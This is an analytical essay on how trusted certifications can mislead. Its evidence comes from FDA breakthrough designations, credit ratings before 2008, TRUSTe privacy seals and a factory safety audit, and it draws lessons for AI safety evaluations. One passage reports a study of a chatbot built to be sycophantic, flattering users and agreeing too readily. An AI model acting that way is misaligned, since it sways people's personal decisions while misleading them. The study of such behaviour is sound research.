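Many doctors also overestimate the evidence that FDA approval and breakthrough designation require. *Physicians' Knowledge About FDA Approval Standards* (Kesselheim, Woloshin and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of internists and specialists across the United States, in which 692 of the 1,148 doctors reached replied. Of these, 73% wrongly thought that FDA approval meant a drug was as effective as others for the same condition. About half (52%) believed that a breakthrough designation required strong evidence such as randomised trials, and 77% thought it meant there was high-quality evidence that the drug worked better than current treatments.

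Kesselheim and colleagues then asked the doctors to choose between two new drugs for a patient with no effective treatment. One was "an FDA-designated breakthrough drug" and the other had promising early results but had not been shown to improve survival or symptoms. Both descriptions fit the legal definition of a breakthrough, but 94% of doctors chose the first. This is weaker evidence of the label's influence than it seems, because only the second description mentioned what had not been shown. A doctor could reasonably prefer the drug with no stated weakness, whatever it was called.

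In a second, cleaner test in the same survey, the researchers randomly gave each doctor one of four versions of an FDA press release. It announced that the agency had approved Procampa, a fictional lung cancer drug, because it shrank tumours. The figures below combine doctors who agreed strongly and somewhat.

| Version of the press release | Procampa improves survival | There is strong evidence of benefit | Would suggest it to suitable patients |
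|---|---|---|---|
| Facts alone | 64% | 61% | 93% |
| Facts and "breakthrough" | 63% | 59% | 93% |
| Facts, "breakthrough" and the speed of the review | 60% | 55% | 89% |
| Facts, "breakthrough" and a warning that the effect on survival was unknown | 50% | 48% | 89% |

The word "breakthrough" had no measurable effect on doctors who had the facts. They did better than the public in this respect, though the two experiments used different texts and questions. The warning did change the doctors' beliefs. It lowered the share who thought the drug improved survival and the share who thought the evidence was strong, each by more than ten percentage points.

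Most doctors who read only the facts already believed that the drug improved survival, which the facts did not establish. All four versions mentioned the FDA's approval, so the agency's name may explain part of this confidence, but the test cannot show whether it does because no version came from a less trusted source. Doctors may also have meant only that longer survival seemed likely, since a shrinking tumour is some reason to expect it.

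The last column matters most for patients. The warning made doctors much less sure of the evidence but barely changed what they would do, and 89% were still willing to suggest the drug. Suggesting it may be sensible for people with late-stage lung cancer and few alternatives. A study that measured only beliefs could exaggerate how much a label changes decisions.

Pharmacists know more about drug approval than doctors but made a similar choice. Herink, Johnston and colleagues (2022), in *Pharmacists’ Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards*, put the same questions to US pharmacists in clinical practice. Two-thirds knew that a breakthrough designation required only preliminary evidence, and 78% answered at least two of the three questions about it correctly, compared with 46% of the doctors. Yet 88.5% picked the breakthrough drug over the one whose limits were spelled out. Only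 9.6% of the pharmacists contacted took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

Herink and colleagues concede that the choice is a false dilemma, but they think the lopsided result suggests that the word influences pharmacists. They also describe the survey of doctors as replicating the effect found in the public. That description fits the two-drug question but not the randomised press releases, which isolate the word's effect much better.

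Familiarity with the term "breakthrough therapy" has not ended doctors' confusion about it. Paquin, Boudewyns and colleagues (2022) repeated three of the original questions several years later in *Physician perceptions of the FDA's Breakthrough Therapy designation* and found that doctors were still more likely than not to misunderstand the term.

### Labels on AI systems

Research on AI labels has mostly examined whether they raise trust at all. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier studies with conflicting results. Scharowski and colleagues (2023) found that certification labels increased users' trust in AI, while Wischnewski and colleagues found no evidence that they did. Wischnewski and colleagues suggest that labels raise trust most for systems people find moderately trustworthy, and little for those they already trust or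 distrust strongly. Even a reliable increase in trust would not show whether readers discount a lighter evaluation, because the certified system might deserve the extra trust.

Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 people, most of them working with AI or software, about labels modelled on the European Union's energy ratings for appliances. The labels summarised an image-recognition model's accuracy and energy use. Interviewees preferred them to technical papers and model cards because they were simpler. One compared using them to shopping for a washing machine, and another said the label "helps me to land on a decision immediately". A quick decision is an advantage when the label covers energy use, but a safety label that produced one would discourage people from asking what the evaluators had tested.

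The interviewees' trust in a label depended heavily on the issuer's credibility, which fits the concern about borrowed credibility. They disagreed about whether the issuer should be the developer or an outside body. The interviews cannot show how much the issuer's credibility matters, because all 16 people volunteered for a study of AI labels and five had previously worked with at least one of the researchers.

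People can also lose trust in a label. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports on focus groups about labels that mark images as AI-generated. Participants had little faith in automatic detection, and their trust was fragile once they saw mistakes. Some also feared that model developers would interfere. Unlike most readers of a safety evaluation, these users can sometimes spot an error by looking at the image.

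In the largest recent experiment, reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to be sycophantic, meaning that it flattered them or agreed too readily. Each person saw either no label, a notice that they were talking to an AI, a notice that the AI was sycophantic, or a stronger notice that also described the likely effect on them.

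The plain AI notice made no detectable difference. The two specific warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their view of its objectivity and their wish to use it again, but only by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. They had limited effect on how far the chatbot's advice swayed people. As with the doctors and Procampa, the warnings affected people's opinion of the source more than their use of its advice.

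A brief search found no experiment in which people read a light and a full AI safety evaluation from the same evaluator, and none that tested how officials or corporate buyers interpret an AI audit statement. The direct evidence on AI therefore concerns labels in general, and the case for or against borrowed credibility has to rely on evidence from accounting and medicine.

### How far the results apply to safety evaluations

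The accounting experiments probably show a larger discount than AI evaluations receive in practice. Participants were given the assurance report, in standard wording, and the researchers checked that they understood which level of assurance it gave. People who hear about an AI evaluation second-hand may have nothing drawing their attention to how thorough it was.

The experiments' low stakes make their results harder to interpret. An MBA student loses nothing by overrating a fictional company's water figures and might read more carefully if real savings were at risk. But participants also give a short document more attention than busy people do. The prices investors paid for rated securities are a different kind of evidence, because their own or their clients' money was at stake.

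Professional readers did better in both fields, but the kind of expertise mattered. Auditors, who know from experience what the work leaves out, discounted limited assurance most. Doctors are experts in treating patients but only use the FDA's judgements, and many misunderstood what those judgements required. A hospital manager or government official choosing an AI system is more like the doctor than the auditor, because knowing their own field well gives them little idea of what a tester can miss in ten days.

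A partial discount can still lead to bad decisions. In the earlier worked example, readers who made only half the necessary adjustment would put the risk after a quick pass at 7.7%, when it is really 13.0%. The bank that accepted risks of up to 10% would go on admitting every system with a quick pass, just as if it had made no adjustment at all. (Points on a confidence scale do not translate directly into probabilities, so this illustrates the problem and does not estimate it.)

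None of these experiments separates the effect of a trusted name from the effect of reassuring wording. The drug studies changed the wording while the FDA's name stayed the same. Bhaskar and colleagues changed the level of assurance and the wording together, and the Egyptian study changed the assurer's profession. The students who gave limited assurance too much credit may have trusted auditors in general, or may not have understood what "limited" meant.

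The two explanations call for different remedies. If the word is the problem, evaluators can largely fix it by stating what they did not establish. Stating this outright worked better with both the public and doctors than leaving them to infer it. If the name is the problem, such a statement would help less, and the case for a separate brand is stronger.

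## What the credit rating failures show

Credit ratings show how people treat a trusted name when their own or their clients' money is at stake. The rating agencies Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. For decades they had given letter grades to company bonds. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, they used the same grades for securities made from pools of US mortgages, and thousands of those ratings turned out to be far too high.

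Whether this was borrowed credibility depends on why the ratings failed and why investors bought the securities. The agencies may have done less work than investors assumed, worked hard with a bad model, or given paying clients the ratings they wanted. Some investors may have cared little whether the ratings were right, because regulations rewarded them for holding highly rated securities.

### From company bonds to mortgage pools

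A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to default, or how much its lenders should expect to lose. The best grade is AAA, followed by AA, A and BBB. Anything lower is "speculative grade", or junk. To rate a company, analysts study its accounts, competitors and plans, and a committee decides on the grade. The company pays for the rating, and investors see it for free. As Becker and Milbourn (2011) explain in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, a single well-known scale lets uninformed investors quickly compare tens of thousands of securities.

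To create a mortgage-backed security, a bank pools thousands of home loans and sells claims on the borrowers' payments. It divides the claims into layers called tranches. Investors in the top tranche are paid first, and investors in the bottom one take the first losses. Before the crisis, the agencies typically gave a triple-A rating to 80% to 95% of the claims on a pool of subprime loans, which are loans to people with weak credit.

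The lower tranches were harder to sell, so banks created collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) to buy them. A CDO is a fund that buys tranches from many mortgage pools, mostly ones rated BBB or A, and divides its own income into new tranches. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to find the causes of the crisis, describes the process in *The CDO Machine*. The agencies rated about 80% of the new tranches triple-A, even though the CDOs held mostly lower-rated tranches.

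A draft of *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) describes how a CDO is rated. The bank arranging the deal sends an outline to a business manager at one or more agencies, who passes it to the analysts. The analysts estimate how often the assets will default, how much investors would recover, and how likely the assets are to default together. A simulation then uses these estimates to calculate how much of the CDO can be rated triple-A. The CDO often has not bought all its assets by this stage, so the analysts work from a description of the planned purchases.

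The bank could also run the agency's software itself before asking for a rating. If the result was poor, it could change the size of the tranches or the mix of assets until the result improved. By contrast, a company that wants a better rating usually has to pay off debt or earn more money. If the bank and the agency still disagreed, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and use another agency.

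### How many ratings failed

Moody's gave triple-A ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. In early 2010, only six private companies in the United States had that rating. The commission's chairman, Phil Angelides, called Moody's "a Triple-A factory" at a hearing covered in Inside Mortgage Finance's *Moody's Faulted for Chasing Market Share* (2010). In 2006, Moody's rated 9,029 mortgage-backed securities triple-A, or about 36 every working day. It eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated triple-A that year, the commission found.

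In 2007 and 2008, Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches across all structured finance, the wider family of securities made from pools of loans. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) reports that nearly a third of the downgraded tranches had been rated triple-A.

A downgrade means the agency has changed its opinion, and some downgraded securities still paid their investors in full. The 83% therefore overstates the share of securities on which investors lost money. But investors buy triple-A securities because they expect the grade to be stable, and a revision on this scale shows that the original grades deserved much less confidence than they received.

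### Too few analysts for the work

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2008) examined the three agencies for ten months and reported that none had specific and comprehensive written procedures for rating mortgage-backed securities and CDOs. These deals had grown quickly in number and complexity since 2002, and some agencies appeared to have struggled to keep up. The agencies did not always record why they had departed from their models or who had taken part in important steps. They also seemed to review securities less thoroughly after the sale than before it. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, said that when the agencies lacked the staff to do the job properly, "they often cut corners".

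SEC Actions' *SEC Staff Report On Credit Rating Agencies* quotes some of the emails the examiners found. One described an issue as "poorly addressed" and in need of checking in the next deal. In another, the writer hoped that everyone would be "wealthy and retired" before the "house of cards" fell. Gary Witt, a former managing director at Moody's, later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the company was "not allocating nearly enough resources to get the ratings right". He added that in 2005 the ratings of mortgage-backed CDOs had not seemed wrong.

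These findings are the closest match in the record to an abbreviated evaluation with a trusted name on it. Investors saw the same three-letter rating whether the analysts had spent weeks on a deal or hurried through it. Reading the agency's published method would not have helped them much, because the examiners found that agencies did not always disclose their criteria and sometimes used an unpublished model.

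The SEC did not show, however, that the most hurried ratings were the ones that failed, which would have required comparing the hours spent on each deal with how the deal later performed. Griffin and Tang also note that the examiners reviewed more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones. S&P's president told Congress that the SEC had found no evidence of the agency lowering its standards to please issuers.

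### A model that more work might not have fixed

The agencies' central mistake in rating CDOs was to assume that the mortgage securities inside them would mostly fail independently. The risk to a CDO's top tranche depends heavily on whether they do. In a hypothetical example, a CDO holds 100 equal-sized mortgage securities, each with a 10% chance of becoming worthless, and its top tranche loses money only if more than 30 of them fail.

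If the failures are independent, about 10 securities will fail, give or take a few. The chance that more than 30 fail is less than one in 100 million, so the top tranche is extremely safe. Now suppose that there is a one in ten chance of a national housing slump, in which each security has a 55% chance of failing, and that otherwise each has a 5% chance. The overall risk for each security is still 10%:

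0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5% = 10%

But in a slump about 55 of them fail, and the top tranche almost certainly loses money. Its risk of loss has gone from less than one in 100 million to about one in ten, although no single security has become riskier.

The housing market behaved more like the second case. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the agencies and banks expected successful loans in one region to offset losses in another, but borrowers defaulted in large numbers across the country. Benmelech and Dlugosz suggest that a main cause of the failure was too much reliance on statistical models that did not adequately account for a shock to the whole economy.

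Some of the best-informed firms in the market believed these models too. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS arranged CDOs and knew what was in them, yet they kept large amounts of the supposedly safest tranches and suffered some of the greatest losses. If investors had merely mistaken a hurried check for a careful one, we would expect these banks to have sold everything they could.

Raymond McDaniel, then chief executive of Moody's, defended the agencies in *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*. He said that for the first several months, the mortgages behind the 2006 securities performed much like similar loans in the recessions of 2000 and 2001. He argued that the triple-A tranches had enough protection against losses on that scale, and would have withstood them if the economy had not deteriorated so badly. This is a fair point about hindsight, but a triple-A security is supposed to survive a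 severe downturn. Top tranches also fail mainly in such downturns, so the first months of data could reveal little about their safety.

A rating agency could have put ten times as many analysts on each deal and still made the same assumption about housing, so a faulty model isn't evidence that a brief review was mistaken for a thorough one. But the failure does fit a broader kind of borrowed credibility. Investors trusted letter ratings because of their record on company bonds, where the agencies had decades of defaults to learn from, and extended that trust to mortgage securities, which had a much shorter record.

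### What one agency added to its own model

The commission concluded that the agencies and banks had too often let mathematical models replace judgement. Griffin and Tang's study suggests that the judgement at one of the three agencies was worse than the model.

They collected the agency's own data on 916 CDOs issued between January 1997 and December 2007. First they checked the model by feeding its assumptions into a simple simulation. The two agreed fairly well on how much of each CDO could be triple-A, with a correlation of 0.82. They then compared the model with the ratings the agency actually gave, and the correlation was only 0.49. The agency had often adjusted the model's result. The adjustment was upwards in 84% of cases, and on average it added 12.1 percentage points to the share of the CDO rated triple-A.

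The weakest CDOs received the most help:

| | Triple-A share by the model | Added by the agency | Triple-A share as rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results | 42.6% | 26.8 points | 69.4% |
| Fifth of CDOs with the highest model results | About 85% | About zero | 85.3% |

For a $1 billion CDO in the lowest fifth, the agency's main model would have allowed $426 million of triple-A securities, but the agency allowed $694 million. The model did not support a triple-A grade for the extra $268 million.

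Adjustments can be legitimate, since an analyst may know something the model leaves out. Griffin and Tang therefore looked at likely reasons for them, such as an experienced manager, insurance, or extra assets set aside to cover losses. None of these explained the pattern. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades up to July 2009, the opposite of what we would expect if analysts were adding useful knowledge.

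The agency also departed from its own standard for how often triple-A securities should default. Among the triple-A CDOs completed between January 1997 and March 2007, only 1.4% met that standard, and more than nine in ten met only the AA standard. Griffin and Tang estimate that these tranches would have been rated BBB on average if the agency had followed both its model and its standard. At the usual price difference between the two grades, the higher ratings were worth about $86 billion across the 916 CDOs. The published version (Griffin and Tang, 2012) reports the same pattern of adjustments and later downgrades.

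Investors who knew the agency's published method would have expected the model and the standard to decide the grade, so they had more confidence in it than the work supported. This part of the record is strong evidence of a gap between a label and the work behind it. It is weaker evidence about abbreviated work, because the agency ran its full model and then disregarded part of the result. A label showing how many days the analysts had spent would not have revealed this.

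### Clients who paid and could leave

Issuers and rating agencies both had reasons to favor high ratings. Moody's revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to $2,259 million in 2007, as Becker and Milbourn note. The SEC's examiners found that people with key roles in the rating process could take part in fee discussions. They quoted an email about a meeting on changing the rating criteria for some CDOs "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals".

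These emails show that staff worried about losing business, but not how much that worry changed the ratings. Becker and Milbourn measured the effect of competition on ratings of company bonds. Moody's and S&P had long dominated that market until Fitch expanded. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew much faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could examine how Moody's and S&P's ratings changed where competition increased most.

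Their ratings rose, became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded, and became worse at predicting defaults. In one analysis, S&P's speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as its investment-grade ones to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. If 2% of investment-grade companies defaulted (an invented figure), about 15% of speculative-grade ones would default in the first case and about 4% in the second, so investors would learn much less from the grade about which companies to avoid.

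To check whether Fitch had grown in industries where defaults were hard to predict, Becker and Milbourn tested whether ratios from companies' accounts had also become worse predictors in those industries, and found that they had not. The results do not look like rating shopping either, since Moody's and S&P rated almost every bond that Fitch did. One explanation they suggest is that competition reduced the future profits that had made a good reputation worth protecting.

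Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) challenged this in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*. They used the same measure, Fitch's market share, but found no relation between competition and inflated ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. The effect on company bonds is therefore disputed, and neither study covers mortgage securities.

Researchers disagree about how issuers' freedom to choose a rating agency did harm in the markets for mortgage securities and CDOs. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches rated only by S&P were more likely to be downgraded than those rated by Moody's or Fitch, as we would expect if issuers had shopped for the most generous agency. But more than 80% of the tranches had ratings from two or three agencies, which left less room for shopping.

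*Rating Shopping or Catering?* tests a different explanation, "catering", in which an agency relaxes its own judgement to match a more lenient competitor. CDO tranches with a triple-A from both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than tranches with a triple-A from only one. If issuers were only shopping, the tranches with both should have been safer, because they had satisfied two independent agencies. The agencies also adjusted their results upwards when the competitor had made more lenient assumptions.

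Catering makes a second rating less valuable than it looks, because the second agency may have adjusted its rating to match the first. An AI safety evaluation signed by two respected evaluators would have the same problem if each feared losing access to the developer.

### Whether investors saw through the letters

If investors had suspected that some triple-A securities were weaker than others, they would have demanded higher interest on the weaker ones. *Do Investors Rely Only on Ratings?* (Adelino, 2009) tested this on mortgage-backed securities issued between 2003 and 2007. Among securities rated below triple-A, those that initially paid more interest than others with the same rating were more likely to be downgraded or to default later. Buyers of these securities evidently had information about their risk beyond the ratings.

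For triple-A securities, which made up almost 90% of the money invested, the starting interest rate did not predict later trouble. Their buyers behaved as if they needed only the rating. Critics of trusted names would expect this, with buyers looking least closely where the rating was most reassuring. But buyers of very safe assets always have less reason to investigate, since finding a small difference in a tiny risk is hardly worth the cost.

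He, Qian and Strahan (2012), in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, found that investors were more sceptical. During the boom years of 2004 to 2006, investors demanded more interest on securities from large issuers than on similar ones with the same rating from small issuers, even when the rating was triple-A. They seem to have guessed that agencies were more generous to their biggest clients. Their suspicion was justified, since the large issuers' securities later lost more of their value.

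The two studies are compatible if investors could allow for a visible warning sign, such as the issuer's size, but could not tell which securities were bad. Like the MBA students who read about limited assurance, investors adjusted in the right direction but too little, and their discount did not protect them from the losses that followed.

Investors also misjudged what a second agency's rating meant. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that they paid more for CDO tranches with two triple-A ratings, but those tranches defaulted more often. This is some of the best evidence in the record that a trusted name can mislead people with money at risk.

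People in the industry have described the same trust. Wing Chau, who ran two firms that managed CDOs, told the commission that stable and consistent ratings had "lulled us into that sense of comfort". Citigroup's chief executive said that $40 billion of mortgage securities with high ratings would "not in any way have excited my attention". Both had reason to present themselves as misled rather than reckless, but the chief executive probably would have paid attention to the $40 billion without the high ratings.

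Other buyers did not need to believe the letter grades. Becker and Milbourn note that many pension funds and money market funds could hold only investment-grade securities, and that insurers needed less capital (the owners' own money, which absorbs losses) for highly rated ones. For example, if an insurer has to hold $1 of capital against $100 of triple-A securities and $5 against $100 of BBB ones, the triple-A grade frees $4 for other investments, whether or not the insurer trusts the agency. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) lists regulators' reliance on rating agencies among the cases that show the limits of private regulation.

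Sales figures therefore exaggerate how much people believed the ratings, and prices only partly correct for this. An investor may have accepted a low interest rate on a triple-A security because it seemed safe, or because the rules let the investor hold less capital against it. Adelino's result is harder to explain by regulation alone, since the rules treated all triple-A securities alike and a well-informed buyer would still have preferred the better ones at the same price.

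### Credit estimates

Rating agencies also sell credit estimates, which are openly less thorough than ratings. They are used mostly for collateralised loan obligations (CLOs), which resemble CDOs but hold loans to companies. Many of these companies are mid-sized and have no rating of their own. An agency that rates a CLO needs to know how risky each borrower is, but a full rating of every one would cost too much, so it makes a quicker assessment and feeds the result into its model of the whole pool.

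Analysts base a credit estimate mainly on financial statements and other documents that the CLO's manager supplies. They generally don't meet the borrower's executives or study its competitive position in depth, and they don't monitor the borrower continuously as they would after a full rating. They give the estimate privately to whoever requested it. The agencies say that a credit estimate is not a rating, although it uses a similar scale.

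The investor in the CLO, however, sees a full rating. A single triple-A rating may rest on a hundred abbreviated assessments, none of which the investor has read. This matters most if the estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose a pool has 100 borrowers and the agency estimates that each has a 5% chance of default. If the estimates are too high for some borrowers and too low for others, the errors largely cancel out and about five borrowers default. If the managers' documents make every borrower look a little better than it is, and the true chance is 8%, about eight borrowers default. Adding more borrowers would not correct this error.

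The agencies limit the damage in several ways. Credit estimates normally expire after about a year, and the manager has to renew them. An agency may treat a borrower with an expired estimate as much riskier, which gives the manager a reason to renew it. It may also assume worse results when a few large borrowers with estimates make up much of the pool, because one wrong estimate could then do serious harm.

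With these precautions, the agency itself discounts the lighter work before the investor sees the result. This is better than relying on investors to do it, because the agency knows what its analysts left out. An AI evaluator that combines a developer's test scores with a few tests of its own could likewise give the developer's scores less weight in its conclusion.

The 2008 financial crisis is weak evidence about how well credit estimates work. The largest losses came from mortgages, where the rating agencies made the same kind of mistake across a whole market, rather than from quick assessments of individual companies.

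### A mark for structured products

After the crisis, regulators wanted investors to be able to tell a rating of a mortgage pool from a rating of a company. In June 2008 the SEC proposed that agencies either use different symbols for structured products or publish a report explaining the differences. The European Union's 2009 regulation on credit rating agencies required a distinguishing symbol. The agencies responded by adding "sf", for structured finance, so a top-rated tranche is now graded "AAA (sf)".

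The "sf" mark after a rating makes it harder to present a structured product as an ordinary bond, and a pension fund can use it to write a rule that treats the two differently. But most buyers of CDOs already knew they were buying CDOs. The mark doesn't provide the information they lacked, such as how many analysts had worked on the deal, whether the agency had overridden its model's result, and how the rating depended on house prices.

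The mark's effect is also hard to measure. It arrived after the market for many of these products had collapsed, while the agencies were changing their methods and governments were rewriting the rules, and any of these could have changed prices at that time. The Procampa experiment gives some reason to doubt that the mark had an effect, because the doctors in it changed their beliefs in response to a plainly stated limit, and "sf" does not state one.

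The SEC's alternative, a report on the differences, could have included the missing information. But readers would have needed more effort to use it, and the triple-A buyers in Adelino's study were apparently not looking for more information.

### Private letter ratings

In private credit, where investment funds and insurers lend directly to companies, outsiders may now be unable to see the rating at all. The agency gives a private letter rating only to the borrower and selected investors. The analysis behind it can be as thorough as for a public rating, but outsiders have little chance of finding out when it is abbreviated.

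American life insurers have bought large amounts of private credit, and ratings affect how much capital they must hold against it. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators set common standards, generally converts an approved agency's rating into an official grade for this purpose. A private rating from a small agency can therefore save an insurer as much capital as a public one from Moody's.

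The NAIC's analysts have compared private ratings with their own assessments of the same investments, and have usually found the private ratings more favourable. That doesn't prove the agencies wrong, since the NAIC's analysts may be too cautious and few of the loans have yet gone through a severe recession. In 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned that commercial incentives could lead smaller agencies to inflate their assessments of insurers' private assets.

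Reputation gives less protection with private ratings than it did with public ones. Every investor and journalist can see when a public triple-A fails, but the failure of a private rating may be known only to a few parties, some of whom wanted the high grade. If exposure is ten times less likely, an agency needs ten times as much future profit at stake to stay honest, and a small agency is unlikely to have that much to lose.

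Borrowed credibility is also a less natural explanation for this market. The insurer may know exactly how much work the agency did and buy the investment anyway, because the rating reduces its capital requirement. The risk of trusting the rating too much falls on the regulator who accepts it and the policyholders who depend on the insurer's safety, most of whom will never hear of the rating.

The NAIC has therefore concentrated on getting the analysis behind a rating to someone who can judge it. For private ratings issued since 2022, insurers have generally had to file a report in which the agency explains its reasoning. Since January 2026, the NAIC's analysts have been able to challenge a rating that seems well out of line with the investment's risk, and the NAIC can stop using that rating to set how much capital the insurer must hold.

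## What certificates in privacy, factories and medical devices show

Researchers can eventually judge credit ratings against prices and defaults, but most other certificates leave much less evidence. Someone who sees a privacy seal on a website, or receives a breast implant with a safety mark, may never learn whether the check behind it was sound. In a few cases, courts, regulators or researchers have established what the certifier examined. Those cases also give some idea of what people took the mark to mean and whether the certifier's reputation suffered.

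### A privacy seal and the sites that bought it

In the 2000s, TRUSTe was the best-known seller of privacy seals for American websites. A site paid up to $7,999 a year to display the seal, often on the page where visitors typed their personal details. Microsoft and eBay used it. To qualify, a site had to disclose what information it collected and how it used that information, certify its own practices, and take part in TRUSTe's complaints process.

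In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether sites with the seal were safer than other popular sites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems signed up to websites with single-use email addresses and installed the programs those sites offered. SiteAdvisor marked a site down if it sent floods of email, ignored requests to unsubscribe, or bundled spyware with its software. The paper discloses that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

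| | Sites | Untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests. The seal was therefore weak evidence that a site was untrustworthy.

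Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which dubious sites have the most to gain from a seal and so are more eager to apply, and an undemanding certifier approves them. In the earlier worked example, developers who doubted their own systems likewise chose the quick check.

TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments, and Edelman found a report of only two revoked certificates in TRUSTe's first ten years. TRUSTe concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. It protected its trademark much more actively. A fact sheet from TRUSTe (2007) lists one company terminated in 2005 and enforcement against 3,018 trademark violations. Misuse of a logo is easier to find than misuse of data, but TRUSTe also earned fees from the companies it certified and nothing from those that copied its seal.

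The seal's early members seem to have been more trustworthy than its later ones. By Edelman's figures, none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. These figures cover all certified sites, including less popular ones, which may explain why the last is below 5.4%. Edelman suggests that visitors learned to trust the seal from its first members and were slow to notice the change. The trend is uncertain because Edelman had no records of the sites' past behavior and inferred it from their recent conduct.

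SiteAdvisor also tested for practices that TRUSTe's rules allowed. Giving an email address to one certified site, Maxmoolah.com, led to 485 messages a week, but the site's privacy policy permitted it to share addresses. The seal could therefore be accurate about what TRUSTe had checked and still mislead a visitor who took it as a general sign of good conduct. Edelman believes many visitors did, but the evidence is indirect. Websites kept paying for seals, and a study of price-comparison sites found that merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers.

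TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to change its policies, practices or website first. This is compatible with Edelman's result, because if applicants started out much worse than average, they could improve and still be worse than sites that never applied.

### The annual checks that TRUSTe skipped

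The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later brought a complaint against TRUSTe, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc*. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe told the public that companies with its seal had to be recertified every year, but skipped the annual review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013.

Reading more carefully would not have protected a visitor. The seal linked to a page on TRUSTe's website that confirmed the seal was valid and led to the programme's rules, including the annual review. This weakens the case for openly labelled tiers, because a precise description of the work helps readers only if someone makes sure it is true.

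TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing. Its chief executive, Chris Babel, said the missed reviews involved companies with multiyear contracts and that TRUSTe had reviewed "the vast majority" of these every other year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). By his account, these companies received an abbreviated version of the promised service but the same seal as companies that received all of it.

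In March 2015, the FTC approved a final order requiring TRUSTe to pay $200,000 (FTC, 2015). That is less than $200 for each missed review, so the penalty alone gave TRUSTe little reason to do the reviews. The FTC also objected that some clients kept describing TRUSTe as a nonprofit until 2013, five years after it became a for-profit company. Visitors to those sites may have trusted TRUSTe partly because they thought it had no owners who profited from it.

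TRUSTe's business survived two public enforcement actions, though it might have had more customers without them. In 2017 it settled a case in which New York's attorney general alleged that it had failed to scan the children's pages of "most or all" of 32 customers for other companies' tracking software, as the law firm Hunton reports. The company renamed itself TrustArc but kept the name TRUSTe for its seal. TrustArc's post about the settlement, *A Children’s Privacy Certification Program for Protecting Kids’ Privacy*, reported more than 1,000 certification customers, and its *Enterprise Privacy Certification* still offers the seal.

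### A factory certified three weeks before a fire

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people. Three weeks earlier, on 20 August, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions, including health and safety.

RINA, an Italian company, issued that certificate under a standard written by Social Accountability International, a New York nonprofit that did not inspect factories itself. A related body accredited the firms that did, including RINA. But RINA never visited Ali Enterprises, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, an account by labour campaigners. RINA had subcontracted the audits to RI&CA, a company without its own accreditation, which carried them out in June and July.

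A buyer who trusted the certificate because of RINA's name was therefore relying on the work of another firm, one the buyer may never have heard of. This is an unusually literal case of borrowed credibility.

A Pakistani government report found that the factory had no fire alarms and that the two exits on its second floor were permanently locked. An illegally built wooden mezzanine burned quickly and blocked the stairs. Survivors said managers had threatened to dismiss them if they told auditors the truth about working conditions.

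*Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) describes an SA8000 audit as covering a company's policies, procedures and documentation. An inspector who mainly reads documents can confirm that a factory has an evacuation plan without learning whether the workers could follow it. Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster* reports that two inspectors examined Ali Enterprises. Fire safety was only part of their task, because the certificate covered nine areas, including child labour and minimum wages.

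RINA defended the audit, saying that the factory had met the standard at the time and that photographs taken after the fire showed conditions very different from those two months before. If so, the certificate was accurate when the auditors finished but out of date by the time of the fire. A manager can unlock a door for an inspection and lock it again afterwards, but a change in conditions after the audit doesn't as easily explain why the entire factory had no fire alarms.

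The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures* reports that a Karachi court later treated the fire as arson and sentenced two men to death. An auditor cannot be expected to predict arson, but the certificate covered exits and alarms, which affected how many people could escape regardless of who started the fire.

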